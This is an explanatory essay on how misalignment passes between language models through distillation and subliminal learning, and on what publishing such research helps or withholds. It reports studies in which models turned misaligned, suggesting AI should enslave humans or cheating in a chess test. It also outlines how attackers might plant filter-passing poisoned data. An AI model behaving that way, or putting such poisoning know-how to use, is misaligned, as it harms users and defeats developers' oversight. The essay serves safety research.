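# Publishing research on how unsafe behaviour passes between AI models in training: who it helps and what is withheld

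## How unsafe behaviour passes from one model to another

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn partly from text that other language models generated. This saves money and often works well, but the newer model can also pick up tendencies from the older one that nobody meant to pass on, including harmful ones. This can happen even when a careful reader finds nothing wrong with the training data. Since 2025, researchers have been studying when it happens, how strong the effect is, and what mechanism causes it. Developers can use the results to keep bad behaviour out of a model, but attackers might use them to put it in, so researchers have to decide how much to publish.

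### Fine-tuning, teachers and students

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that training adjusts. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning can turn a program that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions, or a general assistant into one that handles insurance claims. The base model is the model that a fine-tuning run starts from.

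Fine-tuning changes weights that the rest of the model's behaviour also depends on, so side effects are to be expected. In *AIs behaving badly*, Mew's collection of expert comments, the Victoria University of Wellington computer scientist Simon McCallum says that retraining a model on one thing changes how it responds in many other areas.

In distillation, one model, the student, is trained to imitate another, the teacher. Companies use it, among other things, to make cheaper versions of expensive models. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three forms by who writes the text and how much of the teacher's judgement the student receives.

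In the simplest form, the student copies the teacher's text. The teacher answers many prompts, and training makes the student more likely to produce those answers. Suppose the teacher has written "The soup was too" and gives "hot" a probability of 70 per cent and "salty" 20 per cent, then picks "hot". The student learns only that the next word was "hot".

A richer form of training has the student match the teacher's probabilities on that same text. The student then also learns the 20 per cent for "salty" and the tiny probabilities of thousands of words the teacher never used.

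In on-policy distillation, the third form, the student trains on its own responses and never on text the teacher wrote. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of a software system for training models, explains the procedure. The student generates a response, and the teacher supplies the probability that it would have chosen each token in it. Training then makes the student less likely to choose tokens to which it gave a higher probability than the teacher did, and more likely to choose tokens to which the teacher gave a higher probability.

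Developers often have the teacher model generate plenty of text, remove whatever looks wrong or harmful, and train the student model on the rest. This makes sense if bad behaviour is passed on through the content of the text.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can pass from one model to another through training data that doesn't refer to it. They published the work as a preprint in July 2025, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The researchers first give a model a trait, either by instruction or by fine-tuning. This model, the teacher, then produces material in a narrow format unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. The researchers filter out anything that refers to the trait, fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on what is left, and test whether this student shows the trait.

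In the best-known case, the trait was a liking for owls, meaning only that the model named owls more often when asked about favourite animals. The student was trained only on numbers written by the teacher. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the journal version, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

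The result that worried people concerned misalignment, a model's tendency to act against the aims or safety rules its developers intended. The researchers had a misaligned teacher write number sequences, and they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The students still became misaligned. In a more realistic variant, the teacher wrote out step-by-step reasoning for mathematics problems, and the filter kept only reasoning that was correct and contained nothing objectionable. Students trained on this material went on to give harmful answers to open questions, while students trained on the same kind of reasoning from well-behaved teachers did not. Fine-tuning on narrow data can damage a model by itself, so without this comparison the harmful answers could have been attributed to the narrow data instead of the teacher's misalignment.

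The filters may have missed traces of the traits in the data. Cloud and colleagues looked for such traces by using other language models as classifiers, by showing a model examples of the data within a prompt, and by reading many samples themselves. None of these methods worked reliably. That is weak evidence that the data contained no traces, but the researchers had a better test. If the numbers somehow meant "owl", any capable model should be able to pick up the meaning. Numbers from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, passed the trait to students built on the same model but not to students built on Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The only different models that passed traits to each other were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and the researchers think that both probably descend from the same saved stage of training. The trait therefore seems to pass through a pattern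 in the numbers that works on models closely related to the teacher. The researchers used the name subliminal learning for cases where a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that have no visible connection with that trait.

### Why shared starting weights matter

The preprint also contains a theorem that if teacher and student start from identical weights, a single, sufficiently small training step in which the student imitates the teacher on any material moves the student towards the teacher.

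Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, who extend the idea to quantum computing, restate the core of the theorem in a form that shows why it holds. Fine-tuning has shifted the teacher's weights away from the common starting point by some amount, Δθ_T. The student's first step, δθ_S, is then approximately proportional to

δθ_S ∝ Jᵀ J Δθ_T

J is a table that records how much each output of the model changes when each weight changes a little, and Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. Reading from the right, J converts the teacher's shift in weights into a shift in outputs, which is the only part the student is trained on. Jᵀ then converts that shift in outputs back into a change of weights. These conversions lose information, but they cannot make the student move in the opposite direction to the teacher. This is because multiplying the student's step by the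 teacher's shift gives a result proportional to the squared size of the change in outputs, which is never negative. At worst, if the teacher's shift does not change the chosen outputs, the student does not move along it. The formula does not include the subject matter of the text, which is why a preference for owls can pass through lists of numbers. The guarantee holds only if the student began with the same weights as the teacher, because J is calculated at those weights.

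Zhang and Chen stress that the theorem holds only locally, for the first step of training, and real training takes many steps. Some evidence suggests that the pull persists. Cloud and colleagues had shown that a small student network could learn to recognise handwritten digits although its training included no pictures of digits and none of the teacher's outputs for the ten digit classes. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated this experiment and measured the pull at every step. The pull towards the teacher's skill was very weak but present in about 78 per cent of steps, and the students ended with an average accuracy of 55 per cent. When the researchers cancelled the pull wherever it arose, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, the level expected from guessing. This is good evidence about a tiny image classifier, but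 it does not settle what happens in a language model, where several accounts now compete, including the one in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank and colleagues, 2026).

The claim that teacher and student must share weights has become less strict. The preprint's summary states that the effect occurs only when they share a base model. The abstract of the *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, widens this to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched". As late as August 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* still treated identical starting weights as a requirement and offered an explanation for it. Then Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the requirement on small open models whose training history is public, so that they could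 change one shared feature at a time. They counted how many students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did.

| Teacher and student (number-sequence training) | Students above every comparison student | Typical (median) gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
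| Different starting weights and different order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All four rows are far above chance. So a trait can pass between unrelated models, at least when the models are small and the trait is a favourite animal, but in most cases it passes very weakly. It is fairer to say that transmission is strong between closely related models and weak between unrelated ones than to say that it happens only between related models. The table does not measure misalignment, which Tang and colleagues did not test.

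Askin and colleagues tested misalignment under all three forms of distillation. Their teachers gave bad advice or bad criticism in medicine or sport. The students started from the same well-behaved model as the teachers and trained on ordinary, harmless prompts. Where the teacher wrote the answers, the researchers filtered out the bad ones. They then measured the share of answers that were coherent but unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful. For one model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers averaged 83 per cent and the original model 7 per cent. Students reached 58 per cent when they copied the teacher's text, 67 when their own text was scored, and 72 when they matched the teacher's probabilities. When the prompts were mathematics problems, the students' figures fell to between 25 and 32 per cent, so the choice of prompts affects how much misalignment passes to the student even when all the prompts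 are harmless.

The middle figure is for students that wrote their own text, so the researchers had no teacher text to filter. When they instead screened the student's own writing, in a run with a different model (Qwen3-14B), the student came out as misaligned as before. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment and not only on the content of the data.

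### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a related finding that is easy to confuse with subliminal learning. Jan Betley and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the owl study, reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. According to *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), Nature Asia's press release for their January 2026 *Nature* paper, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a chosen set of questions unrelated to programming, where the original model gave none. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Andrew Lensen, another of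 the experts in Mew's collection, wrote that he would not have expected an advanced model to suggest murder after training on bad code.

The controls again provide much of the evidence. Giordani (2025) recounts in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the effect did not arise after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Because the code in the second control was still flawed, the result suggests that what spread was something like the practice of giving a user bad code without warning.

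It remains unclear how general the effect is. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four models it covers, including Qwen3.5, which is much newer than GPT-4o. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduces the original finding on GPT-4o but also cites an earlier study that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. The 20 per cent figure applies to questions the researchers selected, so it does not show how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

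Emergent misalignment differs from subliminal learning in that the harmful content is visible in the training data. A programmer who reads the examples will find the security flaws, even if they would never guess how far the damage spreads. In subliminal learning, the same reader finds a list of numbers. The two can also occur in sequence. Cloud and colleagues used a model trained on insecure code as a misaligned teacher, and its students picked up the misalignment from data that had passed a filter. Inspecting the data could have prevented the teacher's misalignment but did not stop it from passing to the students.

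### Accident and attack

In every experiment described so far, researchers built the unsafe teacher model on purpose. Outside the laboratory, the same transfer could cause harm in two quite different ways.

Unsafe behaviour can pass between models by accident inside a developer's own pipeline. Suppose a company doesn't notice that its model has learned to exploit flaws in how its work is graded, a habit known as reward hacking, and uses that model to write reasoning for training the next one. Cloud and colleagues warn that the new model might acquire the habit even if the reasoning looks fine and passes the filter. The condition that the two models be related is often met, because developers often start the student from weights derived from the teacher, which Kitkana and Arora note improves distillation. Askin and colleagues also point to earlier work on production training in which filtering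 out the episodes of reward hacking did not remove the misalignment that followed. Testing the finished student may not help either if the inherited trait includes behaving well under test. Partly for this reason, the *Nature* version recommends looking at where models and data came from as well as at behaviour.

The other route is data poisoning, in which someone places material in training data so that the trained model behaves as that person wants. Poisoning does not depend on subliminal learning, and anyone who inspects the data can see most of what an attacker might plant. Subliminal learning could allow an attacker to plant material that passes inspection. To do this, the attacker has to get enough of the material into somebody else's training set, and the material has to come from a teacher model closely enough related to the target. A careless company that distils its own models meets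 both conditions without trying.

This makes accidental transmission look more likely than a deliberate attack, though not necessarily worse. It also means that the same finding can help both developers and attackers. Knowing that related models transmit most strongly helps developers decide which teachers need the closest checks, but it also gives attackers a hint about which models they could target. Researchers call such work dual-use research because its results can serve both protection and deliberate harm. Developers can act on a finding only if they know about it, but publishing it openly makes it available to everyone else too. This raises the question of who gains from publishing such findings, and how much the answer depends on the amount of detail included.

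## What separates a diagnostic from a recipe

A paper on transfer between models can report that students picked up a teacher's misalignment, explain why, and describe how the researchers made the teacher misaligned. Readers can use each of these very differently. It makes sense to sort the content of such papers by how directly someone could use it before asking whether publication helps developers or attackers.

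### Six levels of content

The fact that transfer occurs at all is the least useful finding to an attacker. Cloud and colleagues reported that student models became misaligned after training on lists of numbers from a misaligned teacher. Developers learned from this that filtering the data is not enough and that they should test students for their teachers' faults, while attackers learned that transfer is possible but not how to cause it.

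It is more useful to know the conditions under which a trait passes between models, including which pairs of models, data and forms of distillation allow it, and how strongly the trait passes. For example, Tang and colleagues' comparison of related and unrelated models can help a developer decide which training runs to check most closely, but it can also help an attacker skip attempts that would probably fail.

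A mechanism explains why the conditions matter. The formula that ties a student's first training step to the teacher's shift in weights is a mechanism, at least for that step. Mechanisms also suggest places to intervene. For example, when Kitkana and Arora cancelled the pull towards the teacher, the student fell back to guessing. Mechanisms let readers reason about cases that nobody has tested, which helps attackers as much as anyone, though a wrong mechanism would mislead attackers and other readers alike.

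A prediction method estimates, before training, how much of a trait will pass from one model to another. A developer could use it to reject a teacher model or a dataset without a training run, but an attacker who has the models the calculation needs could also use it to compare options without training on each one.

A transfer diagnostic shows or predicts whether, when, how strongly or by what mechanism a behaviour passes from a teacher model to a student model. A recipe goes further and gives instructions complete enough for a competent reader to produce the unsafe behaviour on purpose. Defenders need misaligned students to test safeguards against them, and other researchers need to reproduce a result to check it. Recipes help with both, but they also save an attacker weeks of trial and error.

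An artefact is a released dataset, prompt, program or set of model weights that works without anyone redoing the research, which makes it the most directly usable thing to publish. It saves defenders and attackers the same labour and lowers the skill they need, since downloading a file is much easier than following a methods section.

### How one study looks at these levels

Askin and colleagues wanted to know what determines where misalignment appears and how much of it there is. They sorted prompts by domain (medicine, finance or sport) and by task (giving advice, tutoring, criticising or summarising). This makes a grid of twelve cells, such as medical tutoring or sports summaries. Every prompt has both a good and a bad answer, so the researchers could fine-tune a model on the bad answers from one cell and see how it then behaved in all twelve.

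Misalignment spread more readily to a new topic than to a new task. A model that had learned to tutor badly in medicine tended to tutor badly in finance too, but it did less harm when asked for a summary. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, in both directions, possibly because the model can tell the user directly what to do in both tasks.

These spoiled models then served as teachers in the three forms of distillation, which the researchers call training channels. For Llama-3.1-8B, the original model gave 6.7 per cent misaligned answers and the spoiled teachers gave 83.3 per cent. The students' results by channel and kind of prompt were as follows.

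| Training channel | Students trained on broad everyday prompts | Students trained on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Student copies the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher scores the student's own text | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Student matches the teacher's probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The gap between the columns is much larger than the gaps between the rows, even though the maths set was more than six times as big. Researchers tuned each channel separately and reported its best run, so a typical run might transfer less. The order of the channels on maths is also uncertain, because a second comparison in the same paper gives 28.0 per cent where this one gives 31.8. Most of that difference comes from one of the four teachers.

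Students trained on maths problems were still several times more misaligned than the original model. In one variant, the students learned to match the teacher's probabilities on the correct solutions supplied with the problems, and their misalignment reached 21.8 per cent. No misaligned model had written those solutions, and checking them would have revealed nothing wrong, so the misalignment could only have come from the teacher's probabilities.

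To separate the teacher's influence from the data's, Askin and colleagues used two copies of Qwen3-14B, one misaligned on medical tutoring and the other on sports summaries. They had one copy write the text and the other supply the probabilities, and kept the prompts the same throughout. The last four columns show the student's misaligned answers for four combinations of text source and probability source.

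| Source of the probabilities | Writer of the text | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutor | Medical tutor | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutor | Sports summariser | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summariser | Medical tutor | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summariser | Sports summariser | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

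Changing the writer barely alters a row of the table, while changing the source of the probabilities alters it completely. The researchers conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment appears in the student and that the data control how much gets through. The data do control the amount for a given teacher, but the choice of teacher affects it too, since students of the medical tutor were misaligned about three or four times as often on average.

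### The same finding read twice

The study suggests that a developer choosing a teacher model should test it on many tasks. A model that tutors badly in one subject probably tutors badly in others, but good tutoring in five subjects doesn't rule out bad criticism in all of them. The developer should then check the student first on the tasks where the teacher did worst. If the developer has to use a teacher with an uncertain history, narrow prompts such as maths problems pass on less unsafe behaviour than open-ended ones, though they don't guarantee that none is passed on.

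When Askin and colleagues distilled misaligned students from a well-behaved teacher, all three channels brought the students back almost to the level of the original model. A misaligned teacher, by contrast, always passed on only part of its misalignment. The researchers suspect the models' extensive earlier safety training explains this difference. A developer who finds a problem late may therefore be able to fix it without knowing which cell of the grid it came from.

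Someone who wants to cause harm would learn from the same results that the teacher matters more than the text, and that some prompts transfer more of the behaviour than others. That is useful, but they would still lack nearly everything else they need. They would need a misaligned teacher that a developer is willing to use. The teachers in this study gave misaligned answers to four in five questions, so even a casual test would have exposed them. The teacher would also have to be closely related to the student, as it was in every experiment. To use the two channels that transferred most, they would need the developer to run the misaligned model during training or record its probabilities, because planting text in a dataset gives access only to the weakest channel. The transferred behaviour would then have to survive any later training by the developer, which the repair experiments make doubtful.

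The attacker's remaining problems are mostly access and concealment, which the study does not solve. The finding is therefore more useful to developers than to attackers. But it mostly concerns the conditions under which unsafe behaviour passes between models, and other kinds of content are harder to classify as diagnostic or recipe.

### A screen that estimates transfer before training

The theorem by Cloud and colleagues guarantees only that the student's first step does not lead away from the teacher. It leaves open whether the step leads almost straight towards the teacher or almost sideways. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, measures this with a quantity called coverage. In the notation used for the theorem, where δθ_S is the student's first step and Δθ_T is the teacher's shift in weights,

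coverage = cos(δθ_S, Δθ_T)

The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. A developer who has the teacher, the starting weights and the training data can compute it before training the student.

Madl first tested coverage on the small digit-recognising network that Cloud and colleagues had used, whose students train on random noise. Across 54 kinds of noise, coverage almost perfectly separated the cases that transferred from those that did not. The chance that a randomly chosen case that transferred had a higher score than one that did not was 0.997, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For five further kinds of noise, Madl predicted the students' accuracy before training any of them, and the predictions were off by about six percentage points on average. One kind had looked like a poor carrier, but the accuracy predicted from coverage was 81.5 per cent,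 and the students reached 82.5 per cent.

So far this is only a diagnostic. But Madl also deliberately changed coverage to test whether it reflects a cause of transfer or merely correlates with it. Adjusting the noise so that coverage rose from 0.012 to 0.042 raised the students' accuracy from 12 to 54 per cent. This is strong evidence for the screen, but it also shows that someone who can compute the score can use it to increase transfer. The two are hard to separate, because Madl argues that a screen can be trusted in practice only if it measures something transfer depends on, and any screen that meets this standard also gives its user a quantity to raise in order to increase transfer.

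The question is still hypothetical for real language models. Madl raised teachers' probability of a single word, left that word out of the training signal, and tested coverage on fifty such harmless traits in each of two model families. Coverage scored 0.94 on Pythia and 0.49 on Qwen, which is no better than chance. Even the Pythia result is of limited use, because when Madl swapped the student's base model for a separately trained sibling, coverage fell but the trait passed just as strongly. The students still received the teacher's probabilities for related words, so this does not contradict the weak transfer between unrelated models that Tang and colleagues found with number lists. A developer who had taken low coverage as a sign of safety would have approved students that had the trait. The checks Madl tried on finished models for other behaviours were also unreliable, which is why Madl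 puts more weight on controlling the teacher and the training process.

Madl's warning about false assurance matters more for developers than for attackers. A developer needs a screen that rarely misses, since one missed case can mean releasing a model with a hidden fault. On Qwen, with the threshold set to raise a false alarm in a fifth of the cases where the trait did not pass, coverage missed 70 per cent of the cases where it did. An attacker who uses a mediocre screen to choose among options loses only some time when it is wrong. So a predictor that is somewhat better than chance may be more useful to an attacker than to a defender, and the balance would shift towards defenders as it became more reliable. At present, no screen for real models is good enough for this to matter much.

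### A ranking that somebody could read from either end

Work on persona features raises the same difficulty more plainly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) started from the idea that models learn many characters during their initial training, some of them nasty, and that narrow harmful fine-tuning strengthens the nasty ones. To find these characters, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features, each tending to respond to one sort of content. They compared misaligned and well-behaved versions of four open models and picked out features that had grown stronger in the misaligned ones, including those for sarcasm, manipulation and requests to drop all restrictions.

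About a fifth of the selected features caused misaligned answers when the researchers strengthened them in a well-behaved model. Strengthening the most powerful one, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never had this effect. Weakening the right features in a misaligned model reduced misaligned answers, in the best cases to about 1 per cent. The researchers therefore had a way to both cause and reduce misalignment before any documents were involved.

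Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the harmful features. High-ranking documents included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination, and opinion pieces with a mocking tone. The researchers present this as a step towards filtering, in which a developer removes such documents before training a model. But someone who wanted to train a harmful model could use the same ranking to choose which documents to include, and rewording the paper would not prevent this. The researchers call the work dual-use research in their ethics statement.

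The results suggest that the list would be of little use to an attacker. Fine-tuning on highly ranked documents, tidied up but otherwise as people had written them, did not reliably make models misaligned. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6 per cent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers a third of the time, and randomly chosen documents had about as little effect. A clear effect appeared only when a language model wrote new questions and answers based on the documents, with rates of up to 10.4 per cent for Gemma 3. Pairs based on random documents gave 4.0 per cent under the same conditions, so the ranking did make a difference. But the existing sets of bad advice that the researchers used at the start had produced between 25 and 35 per cent in the same model, so an attacker who ranked a million documents would end up with something worse than what was already available.

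The defender's use is just as unproven. The ranking shows which documents activate a feature but does not establish that the model learned the feature from them. The makers of the four models have not published their training data, so the researchers had to rank a substitute collection. Nobody has yet removed the top documents, trained a model on the rest and checked whether it resists misalignment better. Vetter and colleagues note that they could not afford to. Filtering would also have drawbacks, because the highly ranked documents include first-person accounts by victims of abuse, and a model trained without any such accounts might be worse at helping victims.

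The ranking gives a developer and an attacker the same information, but who benefits depends on their access to the training data. A developer already holds the data and can delete from it at will. An attacker has to get material into somebody else's collection and keep it there. The developer's advantage is smaller if the data come from the open web, where anyone can contribute.

### Better distillation for everyone

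Some research gives complete instructions for transfer without addressing misalignment. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deal with teacher models that a user can reach only by sending prompts and reading the replies, as with most commercial models. In the approach they improve, a third model, the critic, learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The student writes several answers to each prompt, the critic scores them, and training favours the ones that score best.

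A critic can become good at spotting the student's answers while giving them all nearly the same score. The student then has little to learn from, and small errors by the critic can reverse the ranking of its answers. The proposed remedy keeps the scores spread out and enlarges the clearer differences between them. With GPT-5 as the teacher and a small Qwen model as the student, a judging model preferred the student's test answers to reference answers 25.1 per cent of the time with the older method and 45.3 per cent with the remedy. The remedy increased training time by about 0.1 per cent or less.

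Cui and colleagues' paper gives the procedure in full and links to code, so by the standard of completeness it is a recipe. It is not a recipe for unsafe behaviour, though, because whether the student learns any depends on the teacher. Cui and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that more efficient distillation can also speed up the transfer of undesirable behaviours, which they call a dual-use concern, but they did not measure this. The concern is reasonable, because the three channels that Askin and colleagues compared suggest that the method of imitation affects how much misalignment passes. But the students in Cui and colleagues' paper were Qwen and Llama models, and the teachers came from OpenAI and ByteDance. Judging by the results on unrelated models, hidden traits would pass weakly between them if at all. A student that imitates better should still be better at copying faults that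 show in the teacher's answers.

The paper also reproduces the checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Under its rules, researchers should point out a direct path from their work to a harmful use, but need not mention, for example, that a generic method for training networks could help somebody make fake videos faster. This is a sensible way to decide what a paper has to discuss, since otherwise every advance in computing would need a warning. It is less convincing as a guide to consequences, because a general improvement that thousands of developers adopt could plausibly spread more unsafe behaviour, by accident, than a narrow study of misalignment that a few hundred specialists read.

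### A difference of degree

A journal can't easily accept diagnostics and reject recipes, mainly because researchers have to produce transfer in order to measure it. To show that misalignment passes between models under certain conditions, somebody has to make a misaligned teacher, train students on its outputs and describe both steps well enough for others to check. A diagnostic that readers can reproduce therefore contains at least part of a recipe, usually for a small model and an obvious fault. How much of a recipe it contains depends on how much detail it gives, so the difference between the two is one of degree.

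The difference between a diagnostic and a recipe is therefore one of degree, but the largest step towards a recipe is publishing complete instructions and artefacts. With anything less, readers mainly learn what is true and still have to work out how to act on it. A working dataset or program spares them that effort, which may decide whether people without much skill can act on the research at all. Skilled readers can often fill in a few missing settings, so leaving those out would slow them down but not stop them.

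This makes the label on a paper a poor basis for deciding how much of it to publish. A better basis is what a reader with bad intentions would still have to obtain, build or hide after reading it, and how much of that they could already find elsewhere. Someone who had read the transfer results of Askin and colleagues would still have a lot of work to do, while someone who had a dataset that reliably makes a popular open model misaligned might need only an afternoon.

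## The argument that publication helps defenders

The case for publishing research on transfer between models rests on four premises.

1. Unsafe behaviour passes between models by accident in ordinary training.
2. Developers cannot prevent a kind of transfer that they have never heard of.
3. Knowing the mechanism of transfer leads to countermeasures.
4. Publication brings the warning and the countermeasures to developers who would not have found them alone.

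If all four claims are true, withholding the research leaves careful developers exposed to a fault that nobody meant to cause. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Accidents in ordinary training

Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer at the non-profit FAR.AI, reviewed the *Nature* paper on subliminal learning for the journal. In Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, he says it would be very easy to train malicious behaviour into a model this way by accident. He thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies, stressing that this was his own view. He seems to be comparing only what those companies might do themselves. He also calls it a real and growing problem that people upload malicious data in the hope that AI models will train on it.

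His view of the companies is plausible because they often distil their own models. However, there seems to be no public record of a released model that picked up a harmful trait this way by accident. The closest evidence is the production training work on reward hacking that Askin and colleagues cite, but it doesn't show how often such accidents happen. The lack of recorded cases isn't very reassuring, because a developer who found a fault in a new model would struggle to trace it to data that look clean, and might not tell anyone.

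A laboratory result from October 2026 is closer to the fault developers worry about. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher model that cheats in a computer chess test, where tampering with the game is the only way to win. Students trained on number sequences from this teacher tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Students of teachers without this tendency tried to cheat no more often than the original model. The researchers say they do not know how much this matters in production, where datasets are larger and more varied and may contain material related to the trait. They suspect these conditions could strengthen transfer, but did not test this.

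Other evidence suggests that large companies may be less exposed than small ones. Many researchers save money by leaving a model's own weights fixed and training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that animal preferences passed to students trained with adapters but not to students whose weights were all trained, in any of three open models. It is not settled whether the same is true of misalignment in much larger models. If it is, accidents would be rarer at companies that can afford to train every weight.

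The kind of training data also makes a large difference. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained students on number sequences from a malicious teacher, and only 0.63 per cent of the Llama-3.1-8B students' answers were misaligned. Askin and colleagues used the same model with everyday prompts and found that 58 per cent of answers were misaligned. The two studies made their teachers misaligned in different ways, so the comparison is rough. But a company's training data look much more like everyday answers than lists of numbers, so experiments with numbers may well understate the risk of accidents.

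### Protection without a warning

The second premise is false if taken literally, because developers can sometimes remove a fault they don't know about. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models that they had misaligned on one cell of their grid, using good answers from each of the twelve cells in turn. On a test of 240 prompts covering 29 topics, most of the twelve sets cut misaligned answers to nearly zero, whichever task had caused the misalignment. Distillation from a well-behaved teacher had much the same effect. A developer who routinely finishes by training a model on good behaviour might therefore remove inherited misalignment without learning that it was there.

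It would be risky to rely on ordinary good-behaviour training as a repair. The misalignment in these experiments was conspicuous, and the researchers tested the repair with the same sort of questions that had revealed the misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger, survived safety training. Dubiński and colleagues found that a student model can partly acquire a harmless backdoor from unrelated data. Ordinary good-behaviour training might leave a harmful backdoor in place.

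A weaker form of the premise is more convincing. A developer who has never heard of subliminal learning has little reason to distrust a dataset that has passed a careful filter, and will find no such reason in the data itself. A one-sentence warning can provide one. Cloud and colleagues gave that warning in their preprint before anybody had a full explanation of the effect in language models. According to the Nature Asia press release, the researchers still considered the mechanism unclear when the journal version appeared nine months later.

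### The steering-vector account

In June 2026, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* offered an influential explanation of how a teacher model passes behaviour to a student. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to compute the next token. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour in a particular way. According to the paper, an instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much as a steering vector would, and the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's output.

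The researchers calculated the teacher's vector by comparing the original model's activations with and without the instruction:

v_teacher = average over prompts x of [ h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x) ]

Here h is the activations and x is a prompt. The student's vector, v_student, is the average difference between the trained student's activations and the original model's when both receive the neutral instruction. If the account is right, the two vectors should point in similar directions. They became steadily more alike during training, but this barely happened with students trained on ordinary number lists.

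Similar directions could still be a side effect of something else, so the researchers manipulated the vectors in both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations but kept the instruction, the resulting data transmitted almost none of the preference. When they removed the instruction and added the vector, the data transmitted the preference. Adding the student's vector to an untrained model also produced the preference, and cancelling it in the trained student removed more than half the effect.

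Lists of numbers can carry a preference because a vector added to the activations affects everything the model writes, including its choice of numbers. The filter removes the effects that a reader would recognise, such as mentions of cats, and leaves arbitrary ones. A student built on the same model can reproduce the arbitrary effects by shifting its own activations in the same direction, and that shift also brings a liking for cats. In an unrelated model, those effects don't correspond to the same direction. Consistent with this, vectors reliably helped models predict lists written by the same model, while OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting lists written by Qwen.

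The account also helps predict which traits will pass to students. If an instruction has little effect when researchers turn it into a vector, the corresponding trait should not pass. Across sixteen animals in Qwen2.5-7B, the strength of the vector's effect and the strength of the student's preference had a rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly. No student picked up a preference for any of the four animals whose vectors had no effect.

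The researchers do not claim to have explained everything. In Qwen, the student's vector reproduced only part of the preference, and cancelling it removed only part. Most of the teachers were given an instruction rather than fine-tuned, and the traits were mainly harmless preferences. The results are strong evidence about simple preferences but much weaker evidence about misalignment.

### Traits that one vector cannot reproduce

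Two later studies found cases that do not fit the account well. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* compares students of teachers given an instruction with students of teachers steered by a vector. The students of steered teachers clearly reproduced the vector at the layer where the researchers had applied it. The students of instructed teachers showed no such match, although they had acquired their teachers' preference just as well.

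This comparison is less damaging than it looks because the researchers built their reference vectors by asking the model to talk about different animals, whereas the earlier study built its vectors from the teacher's own instruction. The students might have learned a vector that the comparison missed. But the researchers also trained a single vector directly on the number lists. It picked up the preference from steered teachers' lists but failed to do so reliably from instructed teachers' lists. This result is harder to dismiss, although the researchers tried only one layer in each of two models.

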